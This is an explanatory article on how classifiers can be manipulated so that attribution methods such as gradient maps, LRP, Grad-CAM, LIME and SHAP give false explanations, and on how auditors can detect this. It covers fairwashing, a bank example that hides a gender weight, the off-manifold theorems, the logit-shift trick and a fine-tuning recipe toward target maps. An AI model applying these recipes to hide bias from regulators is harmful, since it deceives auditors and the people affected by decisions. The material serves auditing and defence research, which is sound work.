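# Training classifiers to give false explanations, and detecting the classifiers that do

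## Classifiers, explanations and the auditor who relies on them

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes. It might label a photograph "elephant" or "fire engine", or a loan applicant "likely to repay" or "likely to default". Many classifiers are neural networks with millions of adjustable numbers, and nobody can tell by looking at those numbers why the network turned a particular applicant down. Researchers have therefore developed post-hoc explanation methods, which compute an account of a finished model's predictions. These methods usually produce an attribution map, which scores each input feature or pixel for its part in one prediction. An attribution map drawn over an image is called a heatmap. Developers use attribution maps to find faults in a model, and a regulator might use them to check whether it treats people fairly. Since 2019, however, several research groups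 have demonstrated model manipulation, in which a model's maker trains it so that standard methods return an account the maker has chosen, while its predictions hardly change.

*Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation* (Heo, Joo and Moon, 2019) gives the example of a company that wants to deploy a neural network to predict people's income. A regulator will check the model's accuracy, which takes only labelled records that the company did not train on, and its fairness, which is harder to check. To see whether the model relies on race, the regulator runs an explanation method. The developer knows that the model is biased and trains it a little further instead of removing the bias, adding a penalty that grows with the importance the explanation gives to race and sex. Heo and colleagues tested this on Adult, a public data set for income prediction, using a network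 with eight convolutional layers. The original network's attribution map gave both features high importance. After the extra training, the map no longer did, and the accuracy was essentially the same, though the paper gives no figure for it.

A regulator who can run the retrained model can change an applicant's recorded sex, leave everything else alone and see whether the prediction changes. Heo and colleagues therefore go too far when they say that the regulator has no way to detect the bias without the original model or the training data. The paper also does not test whether the retrained income model still used race and sex, although it runs a similar test on an image classifier. This matters because, if the model had stopped using them, the developer would have repaired it by accident.

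### Scores, gradients and further training

A neural network takes an input $x$, a list of $d$ numbers such as pixel intensities or a person's age and working hours, and passes it through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the products and applies a simple non-linear function, most often the ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. The resulting values are the layer's activations. The last layer produces one number for each class $c$, the logit $z_c$, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

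$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The class with the largest logit is the prediction. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves all the probabilities as they were.

The gradient of a logit with respect to the input is a list of $d$ slopes. Its $i$-th entry, $\partial z_c/\partial x_i$, is the rate at which the logit changes as feature $i$ increases and the other features stay fixed. Training also uses gradients, but with respect to the weights. The training program computes a loss, a number that measures how wrong the predictions are, and repeatedly moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers it. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained network, usually in small steps so that the network keeps most of its abilities. If the developer adds a second term to the loss, the weights settle where the sum of the two terms is low.

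### What the explanation methods compute

The simplest attribution map is the input gradient, often with the signs removed. A common variant multiplies each derivative by the feature's value, $x_i\,\partial z_c/\partial x_i$. In a linear model this product is exactly the contribution of feature $i$ to the score. In a neural network the gradient at one point can mislead. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a one-variable network, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$. Its output rises from 0 to 1 between $x=0$ and $x=2$, but it is flat beyond $x=1$, so the gradient at $x=2$ is zero and the only feature gets no credit.

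Their remedy, integrated gradients, compares the input $x$ with a neutral baseline $x'$, such as a black image, and adds up the slopes along the straight line between the two:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Here $F$ is the output being explained. The attributions sum to $F(x) - F(x')$, and in the example the single feature receives the whole difference, which is 1.

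Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, starts from the class score and hands it back through the network, layer by layer, until it reaches the pixels. Each neuron $j$ divides its relevance $R_j$ among the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what they contributed. In one common version only positive weights count:

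$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}^{+}}{\sum_k a_k w_{kj}^{+}}\,R_j$$

where $a_i$ is an activation and $w_{ij}^{+}$ the positive part of a weight. *What is relevant in a text document?*, which applies LRP to text, describes the governing idea as conservation: the relevances in every layer sum to the class score. The result depends on how the network is built as well as on what it computes. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that two networks with identical outputs on every possible input can receive different LRP maps, which cannot happen with gradients.

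Grad-CAM, from Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, works on image networks and stops at the last convolutional layer. The activations there form a stack of small grids, or feature maps, $A^k$, each of which responds to some visual pattern. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the logit over each grid to get a weight $\alpha_k$, then forms

$$L = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big)$$

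The ReLU keeps only the regions that count in favour of the class. The heatmap is coarse, 14 by 14 cells in a standard network such as VGG.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which treats the classifier as a black box and so needs no gradients. LIME imitates the classifier near one input with a model simple enough to read. It makes many altered copies of the input, for instance by greying out random patches of an image or dropping random words from a text, and records the classifier's output on each. It then fits a linear model $g$ to those outputs, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. The coefficients of $g$ are the explanation. Formally, LIME minimises $\mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x) + \Omega(g)$, where $\mathcal{L}$ is the mismatch between $g$ and the classifier $f$, weighted by closeness $\pi_x$, and $\Omega$ penalises the complexity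 of $g$.

SHAP borrows from game theory a rule for dividing a payout among players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, define $v(S)$ as the model's expected output when only the features in the set $S$ are known. The score of feature $i$ is its average effect when it joins the features already known, taken over all possible sets:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big(v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big)$$

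where $F$ is the set of all features. Most models cannot accept an input with blanks in it. The software therefore fills the unknown features with values from other records, the background data, and averages the outputs. Kernel SHAP, the general-purpose version, estimates the scores with a weighted linear regression much like LIME's.

Input gradients, gradient times input, integrated gradients, LRP and Grad-CAM all use the network's gradients or activations, so running them normally requires white-box access, which means being able to inspect the weights. LIME and Kernel SHAP only send inputs to the model and read its outputs, so black-box access is enough, and the model need not be a neural network.

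The difference also matters to a manipulator. A map computed from gradients or activations depends smoothly enough on the weights that a developer can include it in the training loss and push it towards a chosen result. LIME and SHAP feed the model artificial inputs, so a developer can instead build a model that detects such inputs and applies a harmless-looking rule to them. Sundararajan and colleagues had already noted in 2017 that SHAP-type methods evaluate a network on mixed inputs that may be very unlike its training data. They speculated that this could distort the attributions, though they were not considering deliberate attacks.

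### The manipulator and the auditor

In the income case, the model's owner manipulates it to pass an inspection. The manipulator could also be an outside firm that trains the model under contract, a setting that Baniecki and Biecek (2023) mention in *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence*, their survey of more than 50 papers. The client may then be deceived along with the regulator. A supplier of pretrained weights could also manipulate them. Heo and colleagues began their image experiments with networks that anyone can download, so preparing a manipulated copy takes no privileged access.

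All of them control the weights, and usually the training data and the loss too. They do not control the explanation method, which the auditor runs unmodified, or the inputs the auditor chooses to explain. An owner may well know in advance which method the auditor will use. The attack in the income case depends on knowing this, because the penalty has to include the method's output.

Some things must stay as they were, or the manipulation defeats itself. Baniecki and Biecek write the explanation of model $f$ at input $x$ as $g(f,x)$ and describe the attack as a change from $f$ to $f'$ such that, over the data,

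$$f'(x) \approx f(x) \quad\text{while}\quad g(f',x) \neq g(f,x)$$

Heo and colleagues set a weaker condition, that overall accuracy should hold. Two models with equal accuracy can still disagree about particular people, and an auditor who had kept the first model's predictions might notice. Neither condition addresses whether $f'$ still relies on the features that the new explanation leaves out, which is what an auditor cares about most. A study that claims to have hidden a bias has to show separately that the model still relies on those features.

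The auditor sees the manipulated model, or only its outputs, along with its accuracy on held-out data and the explanations the chosen method returns. The auditor normally has no access to the original model or its maps, and so has nothing to compare with. White-box access is often unrealistic in practice, according to work on black-box audits cited in *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025). Without white-box access, the auditor is limited to LIME, Kernel SHAP and direct tests of the model's behaviour.

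### Other routes to a false explanation

An auditor can receive a misleading map even if no one has changed the model. The crudest way to produce one is to compute the explanations from a different model, which a company can do if it produces the explanations itself. Using explanations to make an unfair model appear fair is called fairwashing. As *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes it, the company builds a proxy whose predictions are close to those of the unfair model but whose explanations look fair, and shows the auditor the proxy's explanations.

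A counterfactual explanation tells an applicant which changes to their data would have led to a different decision. There are usually several correct ones, so a provider can mislead in a milder way, without a proxy, by picking the most convenient. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) deals with this practice. Cherry-picking and using a proxy both become much harder once the auditor runs the explanation method on the deployed model, but model manipulation is designed to work even then.

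A company can also distort an explanation through its choice of background data. For a linear model with independent features, Lundberg and Lee's SHAP formula reduces to $\phi_i = w_i\,(x_i - \mathbb{E}[x_i])$, where $w_i$ is the feature's weight and $\mathbb{E}[x_i]$ is the feature's average in the background data. Suppose the company explains its decisions about women and supplies a background set that contains only women. Then $x_i$ equals the average, and sex receives a score of zero however large its weight. Measures of fairness have the same weakness. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* notes that demographic parity, which compares the rates of favourable decisions between groups, is estimated from a sample and so depends on who drew the sample. An auditor can prevent this manipulation by drawing the data independently.

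The remaining route, perturbing a single input, has the longest record of experiments. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) searched for changes to an image, too small to see, that would alter the attribution map as much as possible without changing the predicted class. They tested input gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, a relative of LRP, on 512 correctly classified ImageNet photographs. Their designed perturbations changed the maps far more than random noise did, and integrated gradients were the most robust of the three methods. But random noise also changed the maps substantially, so some of the fragility doesn't depend on an adversary. At one strength they tested, the maps before and after adding noise shared on average fewer than 30% of their 1,000 highest-scoring pixels.

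Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, went further and made the map match a target explanation of their choice. Starting from an image $x$, they adjusted the pixels of a copy $x_{\mathrm{adv}}$ to minimise

$$\|h(x_{\mathrm{adv}}) - h^t\|^2 + \gamma\,\|g(x_{\mathrm{adv}}) - g(x)\|^2$$

where $h$ is the attribution map, $h^t$ the target, $g$ now stands for the network's output and $\gamma$ sets the balance. The search runs into a technical snag, because the slope of a ReLU network is constant almost everywhere locally and gives the optimiser nothing to follow. They therefore searched on a smoothed copy of the network and then tested the finished image on the original. Over 100 images for each of six explanation methods, no classification changed, and the median change in the output was of the order of 0.001. A photograph of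 a dog could carry the heatmap of a cat.

Newer kinds of model have the same problem. CLIP, a vision-language model, places images and texts in a common space, and users explain its answers with a heatmap showing how similar each patch of the image is to the text. In *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations*, Babadi and Karimipour (2026) altered images so that the heatmap shifted towards an irrelevant object while the probabilities changed by at most 0.004. They measured the overlap between the top patches before and after the alteration, as the number of patches in both sets divided by the number in either. On ImageNet the overlap fell to between 0.45 and 0.55, depending on the version of CLIP. The shift was partial, since roughly six in ten of the top patches stayed the same even at 0.45. On Flickr30k, another image collection, the overlap never fell below 0.73.

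*The Perceived Fragility of Explanations in Audio Models* (Kitłowski, Wiącek and Modrzejewski, 2026) reports attacks on three detectors of machine-made music, using 100 recordings. The attacks added noise shaped to stay below the music's masking threshold, and could shift both Grad-CAM and LRP maps without changing the verdict. One detector, the Audio Spectrogram Transformer, was much more vulnerable than another that tracks longer stretches of sound. The claim that listeners would not notice the noise rests on computed quality scores.

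Both of these attacks use the model's gradients. *EXIAA* (Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo, 2025) uses only the model's predictions and explanations. It blends into each image the most salient pixels of a picture from the runner-up class. At one moderate setting, this changed the gradient map of a vision transformer by 75%, compared with 41% for plain noise. For ResNet-18, an older convolutional network, the attack changed the map by 61% and noise changed it by 52%, so most of that shift was ordinary instability.

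The explanation method still calculates correctly under all of these perturbations. Ghorbani and colleagues stress that the gradient correctly measures the network's sensitivity at both the original image and the altered one, and that the network's sensitivity differs sharply between these nearly identical images. Gradient maps of a manipulated model are likewise that model's true gradients, but it is a mistake to read them as the reasons for its predictions. But an input attack has to be prepared separately for each image, and it fails if the auditor supplies clean images. By contrast, Heo and colleagues changed the weights once, and the altered maps then appeared on validation images that were not used in the retraining.

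## Why a model can keep its predictions and change its explanations

A gradient map shows how the output would change if each pixel or feature were changed slightly on its own, and most such changes produce inputs that never occur in real data. Training leaves the model's behaviour on those inputs largely unconstrained, so a developer can change that behaviour, and so change the map, without changing the predictions that anyone checks. Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020) formalised this idea as a theorem in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*. The softmax function gives a developer a second way to change the explanation while keeping the predictions, and it requires no assumption about the data.

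### Directions that the data never take

Each image in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 28 by 28 pixels, so it is a point in a space of 784 dimensions. Almost every point in that space looks like static. The digits occupy a thin, curved region, because digits vary in only a limited number of ways, such as slant, size and stroke thickness. The data manifold is an idealised version of this region. Up close, a manifold of dimension $d$ looks like flat $d$-dimensional space, much as a bent sheet of paper in a room still has only two dimensions. At any point on the manifold, $d$ independent directions run along it and span its tangent space. The other $D-d$ directions lead off it, where $D$ is the number of input features. Thickening a stroke moves an image along the manifold, while brightening one pixel in an empty corner moves it off.

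Two models with the same output at every point of the manifold must also have the same slopes along it, because a slope only compares outputs at neighbouring points. Their slopes in the other directions can differ by any amount. The gradient of a model $g$ therefore splits into two parts:

$$\nabla g(x) = P\,\nabla g(x) + (I-P)\,\nabla g(x)$$

The model's gradient at $x$ has a part along the tangent space of the data, given by the projection $P$, and a part perpendicular to it. The model's outputs on real data determine the tangent part but not the perpendicular part. A heatmap shows the two mixed together.

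Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, worked out what ordinary training does to the second part in a simple case. Their data lie in a flat subspace, and training adjusts only the first layer of a two-layer network. Each training step moves a neuron's weights by some combination of the training inputs. Since all of those inputs lie in the subspace, the components of the weights that point off it keep the random values they started with. If $k$ of the $m$ hidden neurons are active at a data point, the off-subspace part of the gradient there has, with high probability, a length of at least

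$$\sqrt{\frac{k}{m}\cdot\frac{D-d}{2D}}$$

With half the neurons active and data that span a tenth of the dimensions, this comes to about 0.47. A careful developer can shrink the off-subspace part by using smaller starting weights or penalizing large weights, but a manipulator can set it to something else.

Real gradients point mostly off the manifold, although they don't divide cleanly into signal along it and noise off it. In *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022) regenerated MNIST with an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and rebuilds them, so that every image lay on a known 10-dimensional manifold in a space of 1,024 dimensions. They then trained an ordinary classifier to over 99% accuracy. On average, the part of its gradient along the manifold was 0.31 times as long as the whole gradient, compared with about 0.1 for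 a random vector. By Pythagoras, a gradient with that fraction of its length along the manifold has a part perpendicular to the manifold that is 0.95 times as long as the whole. Bordt and colleagues also constructed a classification problem on which a classifier with no test errors has gradients pointing entirely off the manifold for almost half of the data, so high accuracy does not guarantee that gradients lie along the manifold.

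### A bank that hides its weight on gender

In a linear model, the manipulation takes one line of arithmetic. Anders and colleagues imagine a bank that uses logistic regression to decide on loans. The model adds up weighted features to get a score $s$ and converts it into a probability, $1/(1+e^{-s})$. Gender is coded as 1 for men and −1 for women, and income is scaled so that the highest income in the data is 1. The weights are 0.9 on gender and 0.1 on income, so the model discriminates heavily against women, and any gradient map shows this.

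The bank now adds a third feature, the tax each applicant paid, with a weight of zero. Everyone pays 40% of income, so every record satisfies

$$0.4\,x_{\text{income}} - x_{\text{taxes}} = 0$$

The vector $(0, 0.4, -1)$ is therefore perpendicular to all of the data, and the bank can add any multiple of it to the weights without changing a single score. Anders and colleagues use a multiple of 1,000:

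$$(0.9,\ 0.1,\ 0) + 1000\,(0,\ 0.4,\ -1) = (0.9,\ 400.1,\ -1000)$$

For a man with an income of 1, who pays 0.4 in tax, the two models compare as follows.

| | Gender | Income | Taxes | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 1 | 1 | 0.4 | |
| Original weights | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | |
| Original gradient times input | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Manipulated weights | 0.9 | 400.1 | −1000 | |
| Manipulated gradient times input | 0.9 | 400.1 | −400 | 1.0 |

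In a linear model, the attributions (the products of gradient and input) add up to the score, which for this man is 1.0 in both models, giving a probability of 0.73. But the absolute values of the attributions add up to 1.0 in the original model and 801 in the manipulated one. Gender's share of that total falls from 90% to about 0.1%, so gender almost disappears when the map is normalised to make its absolute values sum to one. This normalisation is common, and Anders and colleagues use it.

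Gender's own attribution is still 0.9, but the bank has added two very large entries that cancel each other. An auditor looking at the raw, signed numbers could notice that income and taxes together contribute 0.1. A simpler test is to change the applicant's gender. Both models give a woman with the same income a score of −0.8 and a probability of 0.31, because changing gender doesn't affect the relation between income and tax.

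A bank whose records also contain a duplicate of gender, such as a title coded the same way, could move the whole weight of 0.9 from gender to the title without changing any record's score, because the two features are equal in every record. Gender would then have an attribution of exactly zero, and changing the gender entry would no longer alter the score unless the auditor also changed the title.

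The large multiplier also makes the model fragile. An error of 0.001 in a tax record, a thousandth of the highest income, shifts the score by a whole point, which is this man's entire score. Real tax systems have deductions and bands, so the bank could not rely on an exact relation between income and tax. A smaller multiplier would make the model less sensitive to small errors. With a multiplier of 10, gender's share still falls to 10%, and the same error shifts the score by only 0.01. Anders and colleagues describe the example as oversimplified. They used invented applicants because the licences of the two credit data sets they first used did not allow them to publish the results.

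### The two theorems

Most data do not lie on a flat plane, and most classifiers are not linear. The first theorem of Anders and colleagues carries the same manoeuvre over to curved manifolds. Let $S$ be a data manifold of dimension $d$ in $\mathbb{R}^D$, and let $f$ be any smooth function on $S$, for instance a classifier's score. At each point of $S$, choose a slope $v_i$ for every off-manifold direction, varying smoothly from point to point. Theorem 1 states that a smooth function $F$ on the whole input space exists with $F = f$ on $S$ and, at every $x$ in $S$,

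$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i} = \begin{cases} \partial f/\partial x_i & \text{along the manifold } (i \le d) \\ v_i & \text{off the manifold } (i > d) \end{cases}$$

We can extend a function from the manifold to all inputs and freely choose how steeply it rises or falls as we move off the manifold.

The proof starts near a single point $p$ of the manifold. There one can pick coordinates $(u, n)$ in which the $d$ numbers $u$ give the position along $S$ and the $D-d$ numbers $n$ are zero everywhere on $S$. With $v(u)$ as the list of chosen slopes, the extension is explicit:

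$$F_p(u, n) = f(u) + v(u)\cdot n$$

On the manifold, $n$ is zero, so the product $v(u)\cdot n$ is zero and $F_p$ equals $f$. But the slope of $F_p$ in each off-manifold direction $i$ is $v_i$, as required. The product has the same role as the bank's $1000\,(0.4\,x_{\text{income}} - x_{\text{taxes}})$, which is also zero on every record and steep everywhere around it.

These formulas hold only locally, so the proof combines them using a partition of unity, a family of smooth weights $\psi_p$ that add up to one, each of which is zero outside its own neighbourhood. It sets $F = \sum_p \psi_p F_p$. Because the weights vary from place to place, their slopes add a term to the slope of $F$. On $S$, all the local extensions have the same value $f(x)$, so this term is $f(x)$ times the slope of $\sum_p \psi_p$, which is zero because the sum is always one.

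Theorem 2 applies this to explanations. Let $g$ be a classifier's score with bounded derivatives and $h^t$ a target explanation. Then another classifier $\tilde g$ exists that agrees with $g$ at every point of $S$, and so has the same training, validation and test error, while its gradient explanation $h_{\tilde g}$ satisfies

$$\frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D}\big(h_{\tilde g,i}(x) - h^t_i(x)\big)^2 \le \frac{d}{D} \qquad \text{for all } x \in S$$

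To derive the bound, Anders and colleagues rescale both maps so that every entry lies between −0.5 and 0.5, which they consider harmless because it keeps the relative importance of the features. They then use Theorem 1 to set the $D-d$ off-manifold slopes equal to the target, which makes those terms of the sum zero. The $d$ slopes along the manifold cannot change. Each differs from its target by at most 1, so they add at most $d$ to the sum, and dividing by $D$ gives $d/D$.

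The theorem also covers gradient times input, where the manipulator divides the target by the input values before choosing the slopes, and a version of LRP that is mathematically equivalent to gradient times input in ReLU networks. It does not cover integrated gradients or Grad-CAM. A manipulator can also attack LIME and SHAP by making the model behave differently off the manifold, where many of their artificial inputs lie. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026), which studies models with near-identical predictions, describes such an attack, in which the manipulated model uses the protected feature on all real data and differs from the original only on other inputs.

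### How much the bound promises

The bound is informative only if $d$ is far smaller than $D$, and estimates of $d$ vary widely. Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, estimated $d$ from the distances between neighbouring images. Their estimates were between 7 and 13 for MNIST, and between 26 and 43 for ImageNet, a collection of photographs with 150,528 values per image. That would make $d/D$ less than 0.02 for MNIST and at most about 0.0003 for ImageNet.

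These numbers may well be too low. *Your diffusion model secretly knows the dimension of the data manifold* (Stanczuk, Deveney and colleagues, 2022) estimates the dimension with a diffusion model, an image generator that learns to remove noise. Close to the manifold, the model's corrections point straight back towards it, so the number of independent directions among them is $D-d$. This method gave 66 dimensions for the digit 1 and 152 for the digit 9. On artificial images with exactly 100 dimensions, it gave 98 and 100, while the neighbour method gave between 34 and 40. *A Universal Nearest-Neighbor Estimator for Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) also suggests that two other common neighbour methods underestimate the dimension of MNIST. With $d = 152$, the bound for MNIST is 0.19.

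An error of 0.19 is hardly a constraint, because the target's entries lie between −0.5 and 0.5, so a blank map's error is at most 0.25 for any target. Even with a small $d$, the bound can be too loose for a sparse target. With $d = 15$ and $D = 784$, the theorem allows an error of 0.019. If a target has ten pixels at 0.5 and the rest at zero, a blank map shows none of the ten pixels, but its error is only $10 \times 0.25 / 784 \approx 0.003$, about a sixth of what the theorem allows. For targets of this kind, the bound rules out a blank map only when more than 60 pixels are at 0.5.

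The derivation also glosses over a difference between pixels and directions. The proof measures slopes along axes that follow the manifold, whereas a heatmap has one entry per pixel. Suppose every image in a data set is a uniform grey, so that images differ only in brightness and $d = 1$. The bound is then $1/784$, or about 0.001. Take a model whose score is half the sum of the pixel values, with a slope of 0.5 at each pixel. Any model that agrees with it on the grey images must have pixel slopes that average 0.5, because that average determines how the score changes with brightness. A manipulator who wants a blank map therefore cannot get its error below 0.25. Along the axis of brightness itself, the model's slope is 14, well outside the range from −0.5 to 0.5 that the proof assumes. The smallest error that a manipulator can reach for a given target is

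$$\frac{1}{D}\,\big\|P\big(\nabla g(x) - h^t(x)\big)\big\|^2$$

This is the mismatch along the manifold, averaged over all the pixels. It can be much smaller than $d/D$ or, as with the grey images, much larger. An exact manipulation cannot alter the part of a map that lies along the manifold, which is why Anders and colleagues propose projecting explanations onto the tangent space.

### What the theorem leaves open

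Theorem 2 assumes that the data lie exactly on a manifold. The usual hypothesis, as Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux (2025) state it in *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators*, is only that the data lie on or near one. *Manifold Diffusion Geometry* (2024) calls the strict version unrealistic for most data, since a manifold has the same dimension everywhere and cannot branch. *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis* (2025) gives direct evidence against it for text, rejecting a smooth structure for the vectors that language models use to represent words and parts of words.

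The argument is weaker but still applies when the data do not lie exactly on a manifold. If a real input is a small distance $\delta$ off the manifold, the two models' scores there differ by roughly the change in slope multiplied by $\delta$. The manipulation therefore alters the scores on noisy data, and alters them more when the change in slope is larger, as in the example of the bank's tax records. The manipulator does not need a manifold for a fixed, finite test set, because a smooth function can take any chosen value and slope at each of a finite number of separate points. The manifold is needed to extend the result to unseen applicants or images.

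The theorem also proves only that a suitable smooth function $\tilde g$ exists on the input space. It doesn't guarantee that a network of a given size can represent $\tilde g$ or that gradient descent will find it. In experiments on small image classifiers, however, Anders and colleagues fine-tuned networks to produce explanations close to a target map, and accuracy fell by less than one percentage point.

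### Adding the same function to every logit

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, described a manipulation that works on any data, because it exploits the last step of the classifier. Take any function $q(x)$ of the input and add it to the logit of every class, so that $\tilde z_c(x) = z_c(x) + q(x)$. The softmax gives

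$$\tilde p_c = \frac{e^{z_c + q}}{\sum_j e^{z_j + q}} = \frac{e^{q}\,e^{z_c}}{e^{q}\sum_j e^{z_j}} = p_c$$

Adding the same function $q$ to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged, on and off the manifold, but changes the gradient of logit $z_c$ to $\nabla z_c + \nabla q$. If the manipulator chooses $q = t - z_c$, where $t$ can be any function, the logit of class $c$ becomes $t$, and its gradient map becomes that of $t$.

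The change is easy to make in a real network. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, took the image network VGG19, summed the activations in the top left cell of its last pooling layer, multiplied the sum by 10 and added the result to every logit. Grad-CAM heatmaps computed from the logits then lit up the top left corner, whether the network was locating a football, a maze or a dog. The change required no training, and further training would not undo it, because the loss depends only on the probabilities and so no gradient passes back through the added connection. The demonstration uses only a handful of images, but adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged for any input.

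The shift affects explanations that start from a single logit, including input gradients, gradient times input, LRP and Grad-CAM in its original form. This matters in practice because, as Anders and colleagues note, people usually explain the score before the softmax. The shift does not affect LIME and SHAP if the auditor gives them the probabilities.

Explaining the probability instead of the logit removes the effect. The probabilities of the original and the altered model are the same function of the input, so their gradients are equal too. The formula that Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, derive for the gradient of a probability makes the cancellation visible. One can rearrange it as

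$$\nabla p_c = p_c \sum_k p_k\,\big(\nabla z_c - \nabla z_k\big)$$

The gradient of a softmax probability contains logit gradients only as differences, so adding the same term to all of them leaves it unchanged. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) proves the corresponding identity for Grad-CAM heatmaps before their final ReLU. LRP has no such guarantee, because its maps can differ even between networks with identical outputs.

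The gradient of the probability nearly vanishes when the model is almost certain, because $p_c is then close to 1 and the other probabilities are close to 0. Lerma and Lucas therefore think Grad-CAM may do better with logits, although using them leaves it open to the shift. An auditor can avoid both problems by explaining the difference between two logits, such as those of the predicted class and the runner-up. The added function also cancels in this difference, which does not flatten out as the model becomes certain.

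Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that logit gradients look sensible in ordinary networks, despite this arbitrariness, because the logits also act as a rough model of what images of each class look like. They strengthened this implicit model by adding a training term to a network for CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The resulting gradient maps were better at identifying pixels the classifier could do without, but accuracy fell from 78% to 72%. If their explanation is right, a clean logit map of an unmanipulated network may reflect the typical appearance of a class more than the features that distinguish it from other classes.

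Explaining a model's probability instead of its score does not remove the slopes that lead off the manifold. The bank's model has a single score rather than a softmax over several logits, so the gradient of its probability is the gradient of the score multiplied by $p(1-p)$, which is 0.2 for the man in the example. All three attributions shrink by the same factor, and gender's share remains 0.1%. Srinivas and Fleuret also show that two models can nearly agree and still have very different slopes. Adding a ripple $\epsilon \sin(m x_i)$ to the loss changes its value by at most $\epsilon$ but its slope by up to $m\epsilon$. A ripple of height 0.001 with $m = 10{,}000$ can change the slope by 10, along the manifold as well as off it.

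## Training a classifier toward a target attribution map

Theorem 2 of Anders and colleagues guarantees that a model with the desired map exists, but a manipulator still has to find weights for it. Ordinary fine-tuning with one extra term in the loss turns out to be enough in many cases. The manipulator starts from a trained network and repeats four steps on small batches of training data:

1. Run the network on the batch and compute the usual loss on its predictions.
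2. Compute the attribution map of each input, using the method the auditor is likely to run.
3. Measure the distance between each map and the target explanation. This distance is the fooling loss.
4. Add the two losses, differentiate the sum with respect to every weight, and move the weights a small step in the direction that lowers it.

The training changes neither the inputs nor the network's architecture. It also needs only modest computing power. Heo and colleagues ran all their experiments on a consumer graphics card, the GTX 1080 Ti.

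### Differentiating through an explanation

In step 4, the software has to work out how the map would respond to a change in each weight. An input-gradient map, $h = \partial f/\partial x$, is already a derivative, so its response to the weights $\theta$ is a second derivative:

$$\frac{\partial h}{\partial \theta} = \frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x\,\partial\theta}$$

Each entry gives the change in the slope at one pixel when one weight changes. Researchers call this training double backpropagation, because the software works backwards through the network once to get the map and again to get the weight updates. *A Closer Look at Double Backpropagation* (Etmann, 2019) traces the method to a 1992 paper by Drucker and Le Cun, who added the squared length of an input gradient to the loss. Researchers later used similar penalties to make networks generalise better or resist adversarial inputs.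 Standard software now computes the derivatives automatically, so a manipulator needs no special tools.

ReLU complicates the second derivative. Take a network with one neuron, $f(x) = v\,\mathrm{ReLU}(wx+b)$. Its gradient map is $vw$ when the neuron is on ($wx+b$ is positive) and zero when it is off. A small change in $b$ doesn't affect the map unless the neuron switches on or off, which makes the map jump. Gradient descent relies on the effects of small changes, and these don't show that a larger increase in $b$ would turn the neuron on.

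Noppel, Peter and Wressnegger (2022), in *Backdooring Explainable Machine Learning*, dealt with this by replacing every ReLU with the softplus function during fine-tuning, as Dombrowski and colleagues had done when they altered images:

$$\mathrm{softplus}_\beta(z) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\big(1 + e^{\beta z}\big)$$

Softplus stays close to ReLU away from zero but rounds off the corner. The corner sharpens as $\beta$ grows, and the limit is ReLU, as *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2020) notes. The slope of softplus increases smoothly from 0 to 1, so its second derivative is positive everywhere.

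Suppose $v=1$, $w=2$, $x=1$ and $b=-2.1$, so the neuron's input is $-0.1$. With ReLU, the map and its derivatives with respect to $v$, $w$ and $b$ are all zero. With softplus and $\beta = 8$, the value Noppel and colleagues chose, the map is 0.62 and its derivative with respect to $b$ is 3.4. Fine-tuning can then raise $b$ until the neuron turns on. After fine-tuning, Noppel and colleagues put the ReLUs back and measured the predictions and maps of the resulting network, which is the one an auditor would receive.

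An attack on the weights does not strictly need an activation function with a usable second derivative, although Noppel and colleagues treat one as crucial. When the neuron in the example is on, the map is $vw$, which depends on both $v$ and $w$. In a larger ReLU network, the weights are also factors in the input gradient, so they receive a useful signal through every neuron that is on. Only the biases receive none, just as the pixels receive none in an attack on the input. Heo and colleagues fine-tuned three ReLU networks and do not mention replacing the ReLUs. Etmann also concludes that the jumps cause little trouble in practice, because averaging the loss over a batch softens them.

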